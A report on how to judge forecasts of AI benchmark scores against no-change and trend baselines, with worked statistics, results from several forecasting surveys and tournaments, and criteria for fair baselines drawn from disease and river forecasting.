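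A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. When forecasts overlap in time, the variance must also include the covariances between neighboring differences.

Suppose a forecaster's error was smaller than the baseline's by 6, 4, 5 and 2 points on four questions and larger by 2 points on a fifth. The average advantage is 3 points and the variance is 8, so DM is 3 ÷ √(8/5) = 2.37, which looks significant. But the 1.96 threshold is only valid for large samples. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses a standard correction for small ones, which multiplies the statistic by

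√((*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*) ÷ *n*)

and compares the result with a t distribution. For five questions that look one period ahead, this lowers the statistic to 2.12 and raises the threshold to 2.78. A forecaster no better than the baseline would get a result this far from zero about 10% of the time (own calculations).

Even this assumes that the questions are independent, but AI benchmarks tend to speed up together. If every pair of differences has a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of questions is

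*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Five questions with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent questions. Adding questions on more benchmarks barely helps, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation, which is about 1.7 here.

Correlation reduces the effective number of questions and also brings the differences closer together, so the variance calculated from them is too small. With a correlation of 0.6, these two effects inflate the test statistic 2.9-fold. The value of 2.12 should then be 0.73, which is no evidence of skill. If the two forecasts were equally good, someone who ignored the correlation and used the small-sample test would declare a winner 39% of the time instead of the intended 5% (own calculations). The 0.6 is an assumption, and five questions are too few to estimate the correlation.

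*ForecastBench* (2024) acknowledges that its significance tests treat questions as independent and may overstate confidence. It suggests that the variety of its subjects eases this concern somewhat, but a set of AI benchmarks lacks that variety. The paper also explains why forecasters should answer the same questions. A hard question tends to raise everyone's error, and subtracting one forecaster's error from another's cancels this shared difficulty.

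Correlation between questions also gives forecasters a reason to gamble. Suppose five benchmarks will either all rise quickly or all rise slowly, with equal chances. A forecaster who gives a fast rise a 50% chance on each question gets a Brier score of 0.25 either way. One who gives it 95% gets 0.0025 in a fast year and 0.9025 in a slow one, which averages 0.45. The second forecaster does worse on average but still beats the first half the time (own calculations). Paleka and colleagues make the same point about politics, where betting everything on one election result gives a better chance of topping a ranking than reporting honest uncertainty does.

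Overlapping horizons reduce the evidence further. Forecasts made in January and February for the same benchmark, each looking 12 months ahead, share 11 months of surprises. Lerch and colleagues explain that errors of ideal forecasts *k* periods ahead can be correlated across up to *k* − 1 periods. Monthly forecasts over two years would give 24 results but only about 2.4 independent ones. Five benchmarks with a correlation of 0.6 would give 120 results, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones (own calculations, assuming the differences overlap in the same way as the surprises). Lunsford and West had the same problem despite their long records, because only two of their 53 forecasts of 50-year growth for each country didn't overlap.

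A practical remedy is to average the differences across benchmarks at each date and test the resulting series, so that one good year counts only once. According to *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024), this test assumes that the differences are stationary and only weakly dependent. A change in the pace of AI progress can violate both assumptions. The test may also have no power if the better forecaster changes partway through, according to *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024). This could happen when a forecaster who habitually guesses high beats a trend during a speed-up and loses to it during a slowdown. The fluctuation test instead looks for differences within shorter stretches, but it is unreliable in small samples when the stretches are very short.

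The test can also mislead when it compares intervals that rarely miss. An interval score adds the interval's width to a penalty for any result outside it. Until a miss occurs, the narrower interval always scores better, and this consistency makes the test statistic large. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) shows that the test can declare the wrong winner with a probability of at least (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance of a miss and *T* is the number of forecasts. With a 5% chance of a miss and five forecasts, this minimum is 77% (own calculation). This is why Lunsford and West used 68% intervals, which miss often enough to be tested on short records.

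It is better to work out how large an advantage a contest could detect before running it, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for tests of AI models. In the five-question example, the differences have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 3 points requires about nine independent questions. If each year's five benchmarks are worth only 1.5 independent questions, reaching nine would take six years of annual contests, or a little longer with the small-sample correction (own calculations).

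## How have forecasters of AI benchmarks done against simple baselines?

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 people, both superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

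According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

### Why the simple rules did so well

Few of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

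When events are unlikely, a no-change rule can score better than a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Suppose ten independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. The rule gives each event 0%, and the forecaster gives each 5%. There is about a 60% chance that none of them happens, in which case the rule's Brier score is 0 and the forecaster's is 0.0025 (lower is better). Over a long enough record, the forecaster would score better, with an average of 0.0475 against the rule's 0.05 (own calculations).

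On climate technology, forecasters expected too much change. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so a forecast of zero would have been much closer.

They underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to the actual outcomes. QuALITY is a reading comprehension test.

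| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A no-change rule would have done even worse on these four. A forecast that predicts too small a rise is still closer to the result than the old record was. For the Olympiad, the no-change rule gives gold a probability of 0% and gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. Both groups were badly wrong but still beat this baseline, with Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, which are skill scores of 0.05 and 0.16 relative to the no-change rule (own calculations).

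Pooling the questions hides this. A forecaster who beats the no-change rule by 0.8 standard deviations on each of these four questions but loses to it by 0.1 on each of the other 34 would lose overall, because the losses total 3.4 standard deviations and the gains total 3.2. The tournament's headline result is therefore weak evidence about AI benchmarks, for much the same reason that a pooled score misleads when some benchmarks move faster than others. The result does show that a no-change rule can be hard to beat when little changes.

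### Earlier contests on MATH and MMLU

Forecasters had already underestimated two of these benchmarks the year before. In mid-2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores of June 2022. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, gives the forecasts and the results. The skill scores in the table are this report's calculations, and the starting score for MATH is from the benchmark's release in January 2021.

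| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% | 0.54 |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% | 0.14 |

Superforecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any model would get more than 20% on MATH. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress.

Planned Obsolescence doesn't compare these forecasts with a trend, but we can reconstruct one for MMLU. GPT-3 scored 44% when the test came out in September 2020, and the record used for the contest was still 44% the following year. A trend line through these two scores is flat, so the trend and no-change forecasts for June 2022 were both 44%, which was 24 points too low.

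A year later, the trend rule would have done very well on MMLU. Continuing the rise from 44% to 68% for another year on the logit scale gives 85.2%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Continuing the rise in percentage points gives 92%, and assuming no change gives 68% (own calculations). Steinhardt also did much better in the second year. The actual MMLU score was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution, and the MATH score was at the 41st. Steinhardt's median for MMLU was therefore too low, and it beat the logit trend only if it was above 85.2%.

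MATH had risen even faster, by 43 points in the 17 months to June 2022. A straight line at that pace reaches 100% in early 2024 (own calculation). Extending this line would have given very high scores, which the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament considered unlikely. This suggests that a trend rule might have beaten them on MATH, though it would have rested on two data points and one very large jump.

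Participants in an older tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus also tended to underestimate benchmarks. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions and found no bias overall, because forecasts that were too low for benchmarks offset forecasts that were too high for computing power and numbers of research papers.

Prieto compared the forecasts with chance, meaning a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range of possible answers. About 70% of the forecasts beat it. Metaculus reported that its AI forecasts "robustly outperform naïve baselines", but according to Prieto, that analysis also compared them with chance. Chance is a very easy baseline, and even a forecast of no progress can beat it. If the record on a test rises from 60% to 65%, an even spread from 0% to 100% has a CRPS of 10.6 points, while a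 no-change forecast has a CRPS of 5 points. The no-change forecast therefore has a skill score of 0.53 against chance (own calculation).

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest survey collected forecasts from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals who found the survey largely through X and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this group was likely to expect fast progress on benchmarks.

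Forecasters answered four of the benchmark questions with a percentage. Cybench contains tasks from cybersecurity competitions, OSWorld contains computer-use tasks, and FrontierMath contains very hard math problems. The last two columns show errors in percentage points, calculated for this report.

| Benchmark | Score shown when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Crowd's error | No-change error |
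|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 25.9 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 47.0 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 38.7 |
| Average | | | | 10.1 | 39.9 |

The crowd's skill score against no change is 1 − 10.1/39.9, or 0.75. On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, models try to improve machine learning code. A score of 1 matches a strong human solution. The record was about 0.6, the median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, which gives a skill score of 0.94 (own calculation).

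Respondents could also give 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, very close to the intended 80% (own calculation from Epoch AI's figures). The share ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. But all the intervals concern the same five results from one year, so this is weak evidence of good calibration.

The weakest forecast was for Cybench. Epoch AI read some respondents' explanations and thinks this was mainly because some people stressed the benchmark's difficulty and did not extrapolate its past scores, while others expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, the median forecast was too high, and some respondents had argued that companies would work especially hard on such a popular test.

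### Outdated starting scores

A no-change forecast needs an up-to-date starting score, and several of the survey's starting scores were out of date or became so while people were answering. In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported scores of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and about 24% on FrontierMath. The organizers then updated the survey's numbers, several weeks after it had opened.

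Using o3's scores as the starting point reduces the no-change forecast's average error from 39.9 points to 30.3. This lowers the crowd's skill score from 0.75 to 0.67, even though the crowd's forecasts and the benchmark results are the same. On SWE-bench Verified alone, the skill score falls from 0.73 to 0.23.

But the o3 score was the wrong starting point for SWE-bench Verified. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that OpenAI counted the best of five attempts, while the question allowed only one. The best eligible score rose from 55% to 62% in December. Binksmith and colleagues also later found that the Cybench record had been 45%, not 35%, because a US government institute had already tested OpenAI's o1 model.

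| Starting scores | Average no-change error | Skill on all four | Skill on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| As shown when the survey opened | 39.9 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Updated for o3 | 30.3 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 62% on SWE-bench Verified, 45% on Cybench, 24% on FrontierMath | 30.2 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The last two rows have the same overall skill score by coincidence. Starting from the corrected scores instead of the o3 scores makes the baseline worse on SWE-bench Verified and better on Cybench, and the two changes nearly cancel (own calculations). The choice of starting scores matters a great deal for a single benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a skill score of 0.23 would suggest that respondents knew little more than that results wouldn't get worse, while 0.62 suggests a fairly good forecast.

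The crowd's near-perfect median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath also overstates its skill, because it combines forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement. According to Epoch AI, the median of the early forecasts was about 30 points too low and that of the late ones about 10 points too high. Measured against the record each group knew, the early forecasts have a skill score of about 0.22 and the late ones about 0.40, compared with 0.98 for the combined median. With the late group's error for FrontierMath and the corrected starting scores, the crowd's skill score across all four benchmarks would fall to 0.59 (own calculations).

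FrontierMath's evaluator also changed partway. OpenAI measured o3's 24%, while Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%, and Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%. OSWorld changed more, because its maintainers altered most of the tasks in July 2025. The no-change forecast of 24.5% was based on the old tasks, while the 72.6% score came from the altered ones. The crowd forecast had the same problem, so comparing it with the no-change forecast is still meaningful, but neither forecast's error is a clean measure of how far models progressed.

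A stale starting value can affect a trend baseline too. The survey also asked about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and gave the current value as $4.7 billion, based partly on August figures. The actual value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling gives a baseline of $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the correct one. The median forecast was $16 billion and actual revenue was $30.4 billion, so the median forecast beat the $14.1 billion baseline (skill score 0.12) but lost to the $19.2 billion baseline (−0.29; own calculations).

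### How would a trend have done?

Epoch AI compares the survey's forecasts with the results but not with a trend baseline. For OSWorld, the survey materials include two scores that can be used to build one. The record was 12.24% in April 2024, set by GPT-4, and 24.5% by the end of November. Extending this trend to the end of 2025 gives about 45% if it is linear in percentage points and about 57% if it is linear in logits. The crowd's forecast of 60% was closer to the result than either baseline, with skill scores of roughly 0.5 against the first and 0.2 against the second (own calculations).

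RE-Bench also has two usable scores, 0.39 for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in June 2024 and 0.61 for the one released in October. Dating the second score to the survey's opening gives a trend forecast of 1.14, slightly closer to the result of 1.13 than the crowd's 1.1. Dating it to the October release, four months after the first, gives 1.38, which is much further from the result than the crowd's forecast (own calculations). Both dates are reasonable, so two scores are not enough to show whether the crowd beat the trend.

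SWE-bench Verified and Cybench have a better trend baseline, because Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts for both benchmarks for the start of 2026. Their method extrapolates Elo ratings and then converts them into benchmark scores. Their forecasts with the best available elicitation were closer to the results than the crowd's on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Result | Crowd's forecast | Two-step forecast | Crowd's error | Two-step error |
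|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 88% | 87% | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Cybench | 82% | 62% | 66% | 20.0 | 16.0 |

The crowd's skill score against the two-step forecasts is −0.23 (own calculation). This is weak evidence that the two-step method was better, because it comes from two benchmarks on which the forecasts differed by only one and four points. The forecasts also drew on different information. Pimpale and colleagues published in February 2025, after the survey had closed, and their data included a score of 62.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while many respondents had started from 55%. But their method left out the gains from letting models reason for longer, which respondents who answered after the o3 announcement could take into account.

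On RE-Bench, by contrast, the crowd came closer than the two-step forecast. The crowd forecast 1.1, the two-step method forecast 0.73, and the result was 1.13. Pimpale and colleagues had no public scores from well-elicited systems for this benchmark, so they forecast what models would score in a simple setup, not the record score. It is fair to leave this forecast out, but the method needs suitable data before it can serve as a baseline. The crowd would have had a skill score of 0.50 against their simple-setup forecasts for the other two benchmarks, which were 54% and 55% (own calculation).

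The crowd seems to have forecast 2025 much more accurately than a no-change rule. It is unclear whether it also beat a good trend rule, because it was more accurate on OSWorld, slightly less accurate on two other benchmarks, and the comparison on RE-Bench was inconclusive.

### An expert panel overtaken by events

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a newer and more carefully chosen group. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel's experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists and staff of leading AI companies. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

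In November and December 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult coding test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, nearly five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

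The test had only 15 problems, though, as a reader of the Institute's post points out, so each was worth 6.7 points. The best models had solved one problem each when the question opened, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, the earlier models had already solved three different problems, so part of the jump came from one model doing what several had done separately. If we take 33% as the result for 2026, the median expert has a skill score of 0.28 against a no-change forecast of 6.7% (own calculation). The final skill score will probably be lower, because the result can only rise from 33%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a record of 53% by the end of 2025, which would lower the score to 0.16.

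Forecasts of FrontierMath scores show how much the forecast date can matter. Murphy and colleagues report median forecasts for 2030 of 75% among experts and 50% among the public. Todd, a member of the panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. By September 2026, the record score was 94%.

| Forecast | Smallest possible no-change error | Forecaster's error if the score stays at 94% | Skill against no change |
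|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, 32% for end of 2026 | 70 | 62 | 0.11 |
| Median of the public, 50% for 2030 | 70 | 44 | 0.37 |
| Median expert, 75% for 2030 | 70 | 19 | 0.73 |
| Todd, 97% for 2030 | 70 | 3 | 0.96 |

We calculated these figures using o3's 24% as the starting score. Todd made both forecasts at the same time and expected slow early progress in both, but one scores 0.11 and the other 0.96. Once a test is nearly solved, its score can barely rise, so a forecast for a distant year can be accurate even if the forecaster expected the rise to happen years later than it did. Todd rightly counts the timing as a miss of more than three years.

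None of these comparisons includes a trend baseline, and the data for FrontierMath make it hard to add one. Suppose someone at the end of 2025 extended the past year's growth in logits for another year, starting from the latest score of 40.7%. Using 24% as the score a year earlier, they would forecast 60% for the end of 2026. Using Epoch AI's later measurement of o3, 18.7%, they would forecast 67%. Using 2%, the record before o3, they would forecast 96%, very close to what happened (own calculations). The 2% score was the most outdated of the three and would have given the best forecast only by luck, because using it means treating o3's sudden jump as part of normal yearly growth.

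Todd offers a more general explanation for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. AI then followed the faster trend, so these forecasts were more accurate than the slower trend but less accurate than the faster one. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on a log scale it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. After correcting both mistakes, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

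Todd did better than most of the panel on time horizons. Most panelists expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, but models reached that in April. Todd expected 6 hours, and in October considered that forecast on track.

One of the starting values shown to the panel was also later revised. Respondents saw that people used generative AI in 2% of work hours in 2024, but a revised version of the source gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Todd reports that most people expected 4% by the end of 2025 and that the result was 5.7%. Their skill score against a no-change forecast is 0.54 with the 2% starting value and −0.06 with 4.1% (own calculations). The revised baseline is more accurate, but nobody could have used it when the panel answered.

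### Grading a scenario by its pace

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, makes dated predictions of rapid AI progress. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), grade it by pace in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. A pace of 1 means progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast. They estimated a pace of about 0.65 for the quantitative predictions for 2025, then raised it to about 0.75 after more data came in. These predictions cover revenue and computing power as well as benchmarks.

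Pace is easy to understand, but it isn't a comparison with a baseline. For a single prediction, it can be converted into one. If *p* is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain, the skill score against no change is

2 − 1/*p* when *p* is below 1, and 1/*p* when *p* is above 1

The first formula holds because the forecaster's error is (1 − *p*) times the predicted gain, while the no-change forecast's error is *p* times that gain. The second follows in the same way, except that the forecaster's error is (*p* − 1) times the predicted gain.

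| Pace | Skill against no change |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who predicts too little progress always beats the no-change rule, while one who predicts too much beats it only if at least half of the predicted gain happens. Scoring AI forecasts against no change therefore favors cautious forecasters over bold ones. AI 2027 probably did better than no change overall, since progress averaged 65% to 75% of the pace it predicted. That average can't be converted exactly into an average skill score, because one prediction on which progress was very slow lowers the average skill score far more than it lowers the average pace.

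AI 2027 predicted that the record on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. The pace of progress was therefore 0.19 times the predicted pace. The prediction missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5, which gives AI 2027 a skill score of −3.2 against that baseline. Extrapolating the recent trend would also have been more accurate. Binksmith and colleagues report that the best eligible score rose from 62% in December 2024 to 70% by early May, or about 2 points a month. Three months at that rate would have raised the record from 72% to 78%, which is 3.5 points too high (own calculations). The two series count slightly different results, so this is only a rough check.

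It can be unclear which prediction counts as the forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a graph of time horizons that contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of the central trajectory in the model behind the scenario. The second number reflects what they meant to predict, but a reader who used the graph in April 2025 would have seen a forecast of faster growth.

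Todd mentions that the scenario represented what its creators considered the single most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median. So a pace below 1 doesn't by itself mean that they expected too much progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo don't report how a trend baseline would have done on the same predictions. If the actual gains were 65% of the scenario's and a trend had predicted 60%, the trend's errors would have been a seventh of the scenario's (own calculation). If the trend had predicted only 20%, the scenario would have been the better forecast.

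### Forecasts that are still open

Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey for 2025. Cotra registered those forecasts on December 13, 2024, a week before the o3 announcement, and writes in Planned Obsolescence that they were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra's forecasts for the end of 2026 come with most of what is needed to build baselines.

Cotra predicts a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record at the time was 154, and adding a year of growth at the rate Cotra cites, 15.5 points a year, gives 169.5. The forecast is almost the same as the trend, so it can't show skill against a trend baseline, whatever the result. It still reflects Cotra's judgment that the pace would not change.

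The forecast for METR's 50% time horizon is more informative. Cotra's median forecast is 24 hours, up from 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The table compares it with a no-change forecast and a year of growth at each of the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026. Errors are in doublings, relative to METR's November estimate of up to 27 hours (own calculations).

| Forecast | Hours | Error in doublings |
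|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Doubling every 196 days (models since 2019) | 17.5 | 0.6 |
| Cotra | 24 | 0.2 |
| Doubling every 131 days (models since 2023) | 33 | 0.3 |
| Doubling every 89 days (models since 2024) | 83 | 1.6 |

In November, Cotra's forecast was closer than any of the baselines, but only slightly closer than the 131-day trend. That difference means very little, because it is far smaller than METR's error bars and METR has changed its tasks since January. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 35 hours on December 31, and the 131-day trend will be closer than Cotra's forecast (own calculation).

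## What conditions make a baseline a fair yardstick?

The most direct evidence comes from epidemiology. *Mind the Baseline*, a 2025 study, sets criteria for a suitable baseline and tests ten candidates on forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza. The forecasts came from hubs, projects that collect many teams' predictions of the same quantities. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93% depending on which of the ten was used, so at least 83% of the models beat one baseline but not another.

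Simple baselines can differ a lot. The ten in Stapper and Funk's software package, *R Interface to ForecastBaselines.jl*, include one that repeats the latest value and others that average recent values, use values from similar dates in earlier years, extend a straight line or let a trend fade out.

No candidate in "Mind the Baseline" met all the criteria. Good calibration, meaning that outcomes occur about as often as the stated probabilities imply, did not necessarily accompany good forecasting. The choice of baseline also changed the ranking of the models, sometimes substantially.

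Even when every forecaster is measured against the same baseline, the choice of baseline can change their ranking if the evaluator averages skill scores across questions. In this invented example, forecaster A misses by 4 points on a fast-moving benchmark and 3 on a slow-moving one, while forecaster B misses by 8 and 2.

| Baseline | Its errors (fast, slow) | A's average skill | B's average skill |
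|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20, 4 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Trend | 5, 4 | 0.23 | −0.05 |

B is slightly ahead of A when the baseline is no change and well behind when it is the trend. A's errors total 7 points and B's total 10, so adding up the errors before dividing would put A ahead in both rows, but mostly because of the fast benchmark.

### What the baseline may know, and when

The first condition for a fair baseline is that its builder fixes the rule before anyone knows the outcome. The earlier formulas gave forecasts from 27% to 63% for the same invented benchmark one year ahead, so someone who already knew the result could pick whichever one made a given forecaster look good or bad. A person who had no part in writing the rule can test this condition by applying the written rule to the data. They should get the same number without asking any questions. Scientists often publish their plans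 before they see results, and *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* is an example from forecasting.

The baseline should also use only information that forecasters could have had on the same date. An evaluator can check this by recording the publication date of every input. Later information can enter through a late test score or, less obviously, through how data are grouped or selected. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, sorted a company's customers by how regularly they bought and redid the sorting for every forecast date, because sorting on the full record would have used later purchases. A baseline built from "the leading benchmarks of 2025" has the same problem if the list dates from 2026.

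Language models are especially hard to check because a model that "forecasts" last year's benchmark scores may already have read them. For a fair backtest, the model's training data must end before the forecast date, and it can't have access to web search. Hyndman cites a finding by Meyer and colleagues that shows how common this kind of overlap is among 22 forecasting models, which are pretrained like language models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets involved had never appeared in any of these models' training data.

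If forecasters may revise their predictions, the baseline has to be revised too. Every forecast should have a baseline with the same date, which is easy to check. The European COVID-19 hub collected forecasts every week, and *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes its baseline, which carried the last value forward and took its uncertainty from past weekly changes. For an AI benchmark, a prediction made in July should be compared with a baseline computed from the record as of July. Otherwise, a forecaster can beat the baseline by reading about a new model in June.

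### What it has to predict

A baseline must predict the same quantity as the forecaster, on the same version of the test and with the same elicitation. The choice of quantity can greatly change how a baseline ranks. Islam and Mohammed compared methods for predicting the monthly value of work on a marketplace for technicians. The company's own baseline, which takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent momentum, ranked second of 19 methods at predicting the market total, and no method was significantly better. It ranked 23rd of 25 at predicting the value for individual customers.

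The two comparisons also differed in their methods, dates and error measures, but the baseline still fell from second to 17th with the same 19 methods and dates. It fell because customers' ups and downs mostly cancel out in the total, which moves by 7% in a typical month, compared with 32% for the median customer. Splitting the customers into just five groups dropped the baseline from second to 14th on one measure. The result was similar on public retail data, where the same kind of baseline came first for the total and last for individual series.

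Averaging should make an index of many AI benchmarks smoother than any one of them, so a rule's success on the index doesn't show that it is a fair baseline for forecasts of a single test. An evaluator can check whether a baseline predicts the same quantity as the forecasts by reading the question's resolution rules and asking whether the baseline's number would count as an answer. For example, a baseline that predicts scores without tools fails this check if the question is about scores with tools.

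The baseline also has to respect the limits of the score. The no-change baseline of the US disease hubs needed a correction for this. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus, gives the rule as

*Y*ₜ₊ₕ = *Y*ₜ + *δ*ₕ

where *Y*ₜ is the latest value and *δ*ₕ is a random change that reflects the size of past weekly changes. The rule makes rises and falls equally likely and cuts off the distribution so that it never predicts a negative number of cases.

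For a frontier score, this rule would put half of its probability below the current record, where the result can't fall. Moving that half up to the record would imply a 50% chance of no new record, which is too high for a test that developers are still working on. A better rule would use past rises and past periods without a new record in the proportions in which they occurred. Any baseline can be checked by adding up the probability it gives to impossible results, which should total zero.

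### How good it has to be

A baseline should have performed acceptably in backtests. For a trend rule on AI benchmarks, a reasonable minimum is beating a no-change forecast on average across several benchmarks, over the same horizon as the question. A rule that fails can still be useful as a floor, but beating it shows little skill.

Islam and Mohammed's backtest is a usable template. They compared six-month forecasts from eight dates three months apart, then repeated the comparison with 12-month forecasts, and the ranking hardly changed. The ranking might not be as stable for AI benchmarks, because a change in the pace of progress causes larger errors the further ahead one forecasts.

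They also reported that more than half of the 5,779 customers were left out, because the company makes no forecast for a customer with less than 13 months of history. A backtest on benchmarks should likewise state how many had too little history for the rule. Otherwise, readers may think the rule works on benchmarks where nobody could have used it.

The baseline's stated uncertainty must also be well calibrated, because a forecaster can beat an overconfident baseline just by choosing intervals of a sensible width. In the backtest, about 80% of results should fall inside the baseline's 80% intervals. A good central forecast doesn't guarantee good intervals. When Islam and Mohammed scored intervals instead of single numbers, the ranking of methods for customers who buy only occasionally was almost unrelated to the single-number ranking, with a correlation of 0.02.

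### Where the conditions conflict

A baseline's rule has to be fixed in advance, but its forecast can change whenever new scores come out. Keeping the rule fixed can conflict with updating the forecast when the benchmark's maintainers revise the test, because a rule written for the old tasks may not cover the new ones. The baseline's builder can include a provision for revisions, but can't foresee every kind.

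A baseline that matches the question exactly is hard to backtest well, because the newest version of a test, run with the latest tools, has almost no history. Older versions and other benchmarks have more history but match the question less closely. The builder has to use their data and should say so.

Calibration can also conflict with accuracy. If a baseline gives the same wide range for every benchmark, that range may contain 80% of results without indicating which scores will rise. A baseline with narrower ranges will often be more useful, even if they contain only 70% of results.

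When a baseline can't meet every condition, the rules about timing should be the last to be relaxed, because readers can't allow for a builder having already seen the outcomes. A short backtest makes a baseline a rough standard, but readers can allow for that if they know about it.

### The simplest rule or the strongest?

Even among baselines that meet these conditions, some are harder to beat than others, and forecasters disagree about how hard a baseline should be to beat. The argument for simple rules is partly practical. Hyndman points out that well-built statistical models are cheap, fast, transparent and easy to explain. A no-change forecast also has almost nothing to adjust, so nobody can quietly bias it.

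Simple rules aren't always easy to beat. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season, and 12 of 18 in the second. The teams may have improved, but the flu also behaved differently, so we can't tell from these counts how much the forecasting improved. A no-change forecast of a benchmark score is hard to beat between model releases but very easy to beat over a year of steady progress.

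The opposing argument is that a weak baseline makes nearly everyone look skilled. *The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill* (Mittermaier, 2007) compares scores measured against random forecasts with scores measured against persistence, the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. Mittermaier considers persistence a harder test of whether an expensive weather model adds anything, but regrets that it can make forecasts look worse. Forecasters who choose their own baseline therefore have an incentive to choose a weak one.

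Hydrologists usually judge river models by a skill score that uses the river's average flow as its baseline. The average is a poor forecast for a river that floods every spring, so almost any model that accounts for seasons scores well on such a river. Coderre, Knoben and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of benchmark selection on spatial patterns of model evaluation metrics*, tried 20 simple rules on 960 North American river basins and kept the hardest one to beat in each. In several strongly seasonal basins, the model scored above 0.5 against the average flow but below zero against another simple rule. A no-change forecast is a similarly weak baseline for a fast-rising AI benchmark.

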